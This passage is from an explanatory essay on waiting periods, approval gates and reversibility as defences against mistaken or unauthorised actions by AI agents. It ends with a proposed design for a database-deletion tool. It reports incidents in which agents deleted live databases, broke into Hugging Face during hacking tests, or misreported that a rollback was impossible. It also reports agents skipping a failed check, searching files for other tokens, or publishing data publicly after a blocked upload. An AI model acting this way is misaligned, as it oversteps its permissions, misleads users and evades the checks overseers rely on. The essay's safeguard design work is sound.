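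The remaining gap is the owners who lost a name by mistake and never recovered it. Some will not have noticed in time, and others will have found the fee too high. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) includes a complaint from the group for non-commercial users that redemption fees can be hard to find, understand and pay. The group wants 60 days for non-commercial owners. A fee discourages cancellation even when detection is quick, so it lowers F(W) just as a slow response does.

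One individual, Alejandro Suca Concha, suggested that ICANN publish how many expired names their original holders recovered and how many went to auction without a fair chance of recovery. Those figures would come much closer to measuring a catch rate. The registrars' and registries' groups saw no urgent need for change and cited the low number of complaints. That number is weak evidence, because an owner who never learns why a name disappeared is unlikely to complain about the redemption period.

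The World Intellectual Property Organization observes in its comment that names rarely seem to reach expiry or deletion, and cites court cases about registrars that take control of a name beforehand. An owner who loses a name that way gets no redemption period, because the period starts only with a deletion, which is the same kind of gap as Railway's.

### Malicious packages and the people who find them

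Programmers have also lately argued about how long it takes to detect malicious software packages. Most software includes packages, which are pieces of code that strangers publish in public registries. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automatic tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. Removing the package does not undo the theft of any passwords it has already taken.

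In November 2025 the programmer William Woodruff proposed that everyone use "dependency cooldowns", a rule against installing a new version until it has been public for a minimum time. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares how installation tools support this. Seth Larson, who asked for the comparison, wants every tool to have a cooldown setting, such as seven days, to give people time to intervene in automated attacks.

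Woodruff calls cooldowns "empirically effective", though he accepts that they won't stop every attacker. Willison (2025), another programmer, agrees, and writes that people usually spot such attacks very quickly, often within a few hours. If that is typical, a 7-day wait is many times longer than detection takes and should stop nearly all of these attacks. A reply written the next day, *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), doubts that waiting is a real solution to malicious packages and concedes only that it is easy.

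Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because other people install the new version immediately, suffer the attack and raise the alarm. There would be no alarm if everyone waited.

Whether this is right depends on how attacks are usually detected. In an invented example, only victims detect attacks, and they take half a day on average when everyone installs immediately. If 90% of users adopt a 7-day cooldown, a tenth as many people are exposed, and the average detection time might rise to five days. The cooldown then protects its users from 75% of attacks instead of nearly all. If 99% adopt it, the average rises to 50 days and the protection falls to 13%.

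But Nesbitt describes the delay as time for the community and security companies to act, and a company that scans new versions as they appear can find an attack without waiting for a victim. If scanners alone took two days on average to find an attack, a 7-day cooldown would stop 97% of attacks even if nobody installed early. So Paterson's objection is strong only to the extent that victims, rather than scanners, find the attacks.

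Even if Willison's estimate of hours is right, it does not apply to the retailer's database. Many strangers, some of them paid, have reason to examine a popular public package, but only the retailer's staff can see a deletion pending in the retailer's account, and perhaps none of them is looking. The retailer also has a small version of the free-rider problem, since each employee can assume that a colleague is reading the alerts.

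### How long people took to learn what agents had done

Three incidents in 2026 show how widely detection times can vary when an AI agent acts by mistake or beyond its permission.

At PocketOS, where an agent deleted a car rental system's live database, the founder was writing to the hosting company within ten minutes.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so it knew within five days of the start. OpenAI, which could switch the agents off, did not find out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

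Detection took longest at the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Agents acted there in June, and people learned of it in August, at least 32 days later.

Only the first of these incidents was a deletion. A waiting period on deletions would not have prevented the other two, and no cancellation can take back information that an intruder has already read. They still show how long an agent's action can go unrecognised. If each had been a scheduled deletion with the same detection time, a 48-hour wait would have saved only PocketOS's data. A 7-day wait might have saved Hugging Face's, but only if its own staff could cancel without waiting for OpenAI. A 30-day wait would have been too short for Medicare by at least two days.

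PocketOS probably noticed so quickly because the loss stopped people's work at once, as happens when AWS blocks a key on request, and had little need of vigilance. An intrusion might not interrupt any work.

Three cases are far too few to estimate an average detection time, and they are a biased sample because somebody had to find each mistake before it became public. Agents' mistakes that nobody has noticed are missing, so detection times probably vary more than these cases suggest, and some mistakes are probably never detected.

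None of the figures above measures how often a waiting period catches an agent's mistake. Google's figures come from its own software and from hijacked accounts, the domain names belonged mostly to people who had missed a payment, and the packages came from attackers. A company that uses agents could collect its own figures. Its logs should already record when someone schedules or cancels a deletion, and the intervals between the two give the shape of F for the mistakes that people catch.

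The retailer can't work out q, the catch rate, from its logs, but could estimate it with realistic decoy databases. It would have an agent schedule their deletion on random days, without telling the staff, and count how many deletions someone cancels in time. If 28 of 40 were cancelled, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. The decoys would need users of some kind, because nobody would complain about losing a database they had never relied on.

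## Designing delays into the tools that agents use

If a trial with decoys shows that staff miss too many of an agent's deletions, the retailer can redesign the tool the agent uses to request them. A tool is a function that the agent calls by name, such as "delete database". The software behind it carries out the call and returns a short text, which the agent reads before choosing its next step. The tool's developer therefore decides whether to delay the deletion, whom else to notify, and what to tell the agent about the result.

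### How an agent behaves when something stops it

An agent loses nothing by waiting, so a delay doesn't deter it as it might deter a robber. The designer has to worry more about what the agent does after it encounters the delay.

Agents often look for another way when a step fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes cases adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. In another, the agent began searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error, much as PocketOS's agent did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

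None of these agents had run into a delay, so it is only an inference that an agent would mistake "scheduled" for another failure and look for a faster route.

Agents have also misreported whether data is recoverable. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin's company. According to the security firm Adversa AI, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. In May 2026 a Railway customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had erased a database volume while investigating a crash. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the change as "Discarded", so the data should still exist. This fits Abdelwahab's account that the agent only prepares destructive changes for the user to review, but the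 customer never confirmed the outcome. Such misreports can make a delay useless, because an owner who believes the data is already gone has no reason to cancel a pending deletion.

The other differences are mostly inferred. A coding session may last an hour, while a waiting period lasts days, so the agent has usually finished long before the deletion happens. Sometimes the software stops the agent early. Claude Code, for example, ends the process after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total when it runs without a person at the screen. The *AgentAbstain* benchmark (2026) tests, among other things, whether agents halt when a tool's reply gives them a reason to, but that ability is useful only if the reason arrives while the agent is still running.

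An agent with broad permissions might also switch off the alert. For instance, if someone asked it to reduce the number of automatic emails, it might turn off the deletion notices. Anthropic lists disabling logging and changing the agent's own permissions among the actions its automatic checks block, but it doesn't report that agents have attempted either.

### Asking first or waiting for an objection

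An approval gate avoids most of these problems, because nothing happens until a person agrees. Its weakness is that people agree to nearly everything.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts; it had reported 93% in March. Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic tested reviewers more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task while the software replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a second model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that the check missed,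 so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and an employee deciding about her own company's customer database would probably look harder. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But even if the real figure were several times higher than 13.6%, most of the dangerous commands would still be approved. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start in a mode that skips the prompts.

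A veto delay takes up nobody's time when a deletion is correct, and the agent can keep working. It also gives people better evidence than an approval prompt, where they have to decide before anything has happened, from a name and description that the agent may have got wrong. During the waiting period the database is offline, so if the invoicing program stops working, staff learn that it depends on the database while they can still restore it.

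The approval gate is better than a waiting period when a mistake produces no such evidence. If nobody would ever notice that the guarantee records were gone, a wait of any length would save none of them, while an approver who catches one bad request in seven would save a seventh of them. The gate also keeps the data if a request goes unanswered, for example because the approver is on holiday. And since the agent is still running when the approver reads the request, she can ask it why it treated the database as unused.

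People can also be good approvers when the question deserves their attention. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, but it does show that people read them. Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that human attention should go to consequential and hard-to-reverse changes, because constant approval becomes a habit. They audited 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only 6 made clear where such checks are placed, and only 2 made clear how to recover. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, but a customer choosing an agent can't count on them.

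The retailer can use both human approval and a delay. If approvers catch 14% of mistakes and, independently, a 7-day wait catches 60%, together they catch 66%. If approvers saw few enough requests to catch half the mistakes, the total would be 80%. Approval is therefore most useful when limited to a small number of requests, while the delay applies to every request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) allows for such combinations. It lists six responses to an agent's request beyond allowing or denying it, including deferring an action and rolling it back.

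### Asking only about what cannot be undone

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask only about irreversible actions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five reversibility classes and suggests a default policy for each.

| Class | Meaning | Default policy | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act | Reading the stock list |
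| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | A further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Placing an order that it can cancel for a small fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or unlimited effort, or the action changes access or availability | Ask each time | Removing a colleague's login |
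| R4 | Nobody can recover or recall it | Never act alone | Emailing customers |

An action counts as R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition excludes some changes that the agent can undo. If the agent posts the wrong price on the shop's website and corrects it an hour later, a customer may already have bought at that price.

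To see how many prompts the classes would produce, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of an agent doing benchmark tasks in areas such as retail and air travel, and counted the calls at which their software would have asked a person. In 1,209 harmless runs, with 8,761 calls, it would have asked 1,904 times. A crude rule that asks before anything that writes data would have asked 1,895 times, so the classes did not reduce the number of prompts. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. If the retailer ran 1,209 such tasks a day and each approval took a minute, it would need four people approving calls full time.

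The number probably stays high because few changes count as R1. Of the 203 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry that change something, only 31 are in that class. A rule that asked only about the most severe actions would have cut the prompts to 1,087. But in a separate set of runs containing attacks, it would have stopped only 9 of 29 harmful actions, while the crude rule stopped 18 and the class-based software stopped all 29.

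Waiting periods could make more actions easy to reverse. In the scheme, each tool's entry can include an optional "undo window" field, which records how long someone can still reverse the action. The hints in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can mark a tool as destructive but have no field for how long recovery stays possible. With the undo window recorded, the agent's software could distinguish a deletion that is final immediately from one that staff can cancel for 30 days.

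But the default policies depend on an action's class, not its undo window. Under the table's definitions, a deletion that takes a database offline probably belongs in R3 because it changes availability, even if any colleague could reverse it in a minute. The software would then prompt someone about every such deletion, and the retailer would lose the main convenience of a veto delay. However, the scheme lets a company lower an action's class for a documented reason, and a long undo window would be a reasonable one.

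Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge several limits. The class labels are drafts they wrote with AI help. Sufi was the only human reviewer. He mostly approved an AI's suggestions in batches, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the labels. All the recordings came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old. Nobody refused the agent anything during the replay, so it can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal or how carefully people would have read the prompts. They also did not test the expiry of retention periods, so they have no evidence about what happens when an undo window closes.

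*POLAR* (2026) includes time limits in its scoring. It searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse an action and scores each step from 0 to 1. A step that is possible only within a time limit scores its full weight, w, until the limit expires and 0 afterwards. A step that only compensates for the action scores w × (1 − loss), so a refund with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72. Anything with an effect outside the system scores 0. According to Waghmare and Sufi, *POLAR* blocks actions that score too low.

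This score looks too generous for a scheduled deletion. The limit holds when the request is made, so a two-day wait gets the same weight as a 90-day one unless whoever sets the weights allows for the difference. The score reflects whether somebody could cancel the deletion, but not how likely that is. The retailer could correct this by multiplying the weight by the chance that somebody will catch a mistaken deletion in time. With a weight of 0.9 and a 60% chance, a deletion with a 7-day wait would score 0.54.

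A pending deletion also lets the person who gave the agent its task change their mind. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies users who revise their instructions while an agent is working, and concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". An agent that has only scheduled the deletion of last year's orders can still keep them if the user asks it to halfway through a clean-up.

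### A tool for deleting a database

Suppose the retailer replaces its agents' direct access to the provider's delete command with its own tool. These settings are reasonable, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the tool | Setting |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | 30 days, which the agent can't change |
| Effect of the request | The database goes offline immediately |
| Database in use during the past 7 days | A person has to approve the request first |
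| Reply to the agent | Status, time of deletion, how to cancel |
| Notice | Email to the database's owner and the engineer on call |
| Cancellation | Anyone on staff who can see the database, and the agent |
| Early purge | Two named security officers |
| Cap | 15 pending deletions for all agents together |

The database service has to enforce these settings itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in five of six common frameworks for building agents, a pause for approval did not hold back other actions running in parallel. The wait should also apply when a request omits all optional fields. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's code for deleting volumes delays deletion by default and records which user made the request. Railway (2026) said it added the delay to its API partly because "an overeager agent" could wipe data in one request.

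**Immediate disabling.** Taking the database offline makes the mistake visible while staff can still cancel, as blocking an encryption key does. It also makes restoring the database simpler, because nobody can write to it while it is offline, so cancelling brings back exactly what was there. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, by contrast, another person edited a file after an agent had, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight trials. If staff have set up a replacement database in the meantime, they will still have to merge the new orders.

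The drawback is that a wrong request takes the shop down at once, so the tool requires approval for any database that a program has used in the past week. Such requests should be rare, so the approver gets few prompts. Each prompt can include a fact that the agent may not have known, such as the number of connections that morning. The check would miss a database that staff open once a quarter, so its owner should mark it in advance as needing approval.

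**The reply.** If an agent asks to delete a database called "orders-test", the reply might read:

> Database orders-test went offline at 14:02 UTC on 1 June and is scheduled for deletion at 14:02 UTC on 1 July. It holds 1.2 million rows, and a program last connected to it 9 days ago. You can reuse the name now. To cancel the deletion, call cancel_deletion with request number 4471. Do not try to delete this database by any other method. Tell the user that the data still exists and that staff can restore it until 1 July.

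The reply begins with success because an error would invite the agent to try again. It lets the agent reuse the name, which removes one reason to look for a faster way to delete the database. It includes the row count and the last connection because the agent can reconsider only while it is running, and 1.2 million rows is a surprising size for a test database. The exact deletion time and the last sentence guard against the misunderstandings that Lemkin and danniel-porto experienced. The reply leaves out the purge command because an agent that doesn't know about it is less likely to request it.

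The instruction not to try another method follows existing practice. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, turns each refused or cancelled call into a message with a similar instruction. Anthropic does the same when its automatic check blocks an action, and stops the agent if the check keeps blocking its actions. An agent can ignore an instruction, so the retailer should also make sure the agent's login can't reach the provider's own delete command.

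**The notice.** The service should send the email itself, because an agent that has confused two databases would describe the wrong one. The email should give the database's name, size and last use, the program and user behind the request, the deadline and a link to cancel. The agent's login must not be able to change the list of recipients or switch the notices off. The email should go to two people in case the owner is on leave.

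The person with the most to lose from an agent's action is sometimes outside the company. In Shi and DiFranzo's example, an agent cancels another passenger's travel, and the operator may have a complete record of the action while the passenger has no notice and no way to correct it. If the retailer's agent schedules the deletion of customers' guarantees, the customers should get an email too, because they are the only people likely to know that a boiler is still under guarantee.

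**Cancellation and early purge.** The tool should make it easy to cancel a deletion and hard to purge early, because a wrong cancellation wastes a month's storage fees, while a wrong purge destroys the data. One click should cancel the deletion and put the database back online, whereas AWS leaves a key disabled after its deletion is cancelled. The agent may cancel too, since it might notice its mistake when it reads the tool's reply. But someone else must always be able to cancel, because the agent will probably no longer be running by the second day. If the agent cancels and requests deletion again, the 30-day wait restarts.

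Only the two security officers can purge, and they log in with a physical key, so an agent can't skip the wait with a password it finds in a file.

If the retailer's agents correctly delete about eight databases a month, a 30-day wait keeps about eight deletions pending, and a cap of 15 pending deletions leaves room for a busy month. If an agent then mistakes 200 live databases for test copies while eight deletions are pending, it can take only seven of them offline before it reaches the cap. Without the cap, it could take down every one that doesn't need approval, and the reviewer would have more pending deletions than she could check in time.

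The cap has to cover all agents together, because one agent can often start others and hand them part of its work. When the cap is reached, the reply should name the person who can raise it. An agent is most likely to look for another route at this point, because this is a real refusal.

The tool covers deletion, but an agent can destroy data just as thoroughly by overwriting it. If an agent changes every price in a database, there is no pending period in which to recover the old ones. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) proposes saving the earlier state before any destructive action so that the software can roll it back. An overwrite can then be undone for as long as the company keeps the copy. Because the database has stayed in use, restoring the copy could erase later changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested an undo step that restored an old value only if nobody had changed that row since, and it left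 later changes intact.

### Actions a delay cannot protect

A pending state is possible because the retailer or its provider still holds the data. This isn't possible for anything that has already left the company.

A sent message is the simplest case. The retailer can delete its copy, and perhaps the recipient's, but it can't make the recipient forget what they have read, so any waiting period has to come before the message is sent. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in class R4, even if someone can delete the message afterwards, and they don't let a company lower that class.

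*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this. It holds an agent's outgoing messages in an outbox until the whole task is finished, then checks them against everything the agent did. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, and only the whole sequence shows that the summary may reveal the key. Cordon prevented harm in all 45 risky tasks tested, while imitations of existing defences did so in 14. The designers ran these tests themselves, and an imitation may do less well than the real product. After releasing a message, Cordon can only keep a record and help to make amends.

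Cordon's outbox works because something examines the messages. A delay alone would add very little, because an unsent message usually doesn't cause complaints the way an offline database does, so nobody has a reason to look at it during the wait. If the retailer holds each of its 500 daily order confirmations for an hour and nobody reads them, all of them go out an hour late, including the wrong ones.

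An agent can also disclose data without sending anything that looks like a message. If it has read the customer list and then opens a web address that includes a customer's details, the website's owner receives them. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore asks for approval before any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. It stopped 11 harmful actions that the crude rule missed, all because it counts web page visits as calls that could send data out. For disclosure, a short list of permitted destinations protects the retailer better than any waiting period. Claude Code's automatic check is also designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or passwords outside the company.

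Some payments have to settle at once. A supplier may release goods at the dock only when the money arrives, and a shopper won't wait three days for a refund at the till. The retailer can limit the size of these payments instead. If the agent may spend at most B a day without asking, and somebody takes D days to recognise that the payments are wrong and R to stop them, the loss is at most about

B × (D + R).

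If an agent can spend at most $500 a day and it takes five days to notice and stop the wrong payments, the loss is at most $2,500. A list of approved payees reduces the risk further, though it wouldn't catch a payment of the wrong amount to the right supplier. Payments above the limit can go to a person for approval, and they should be few enough for her to read each one.
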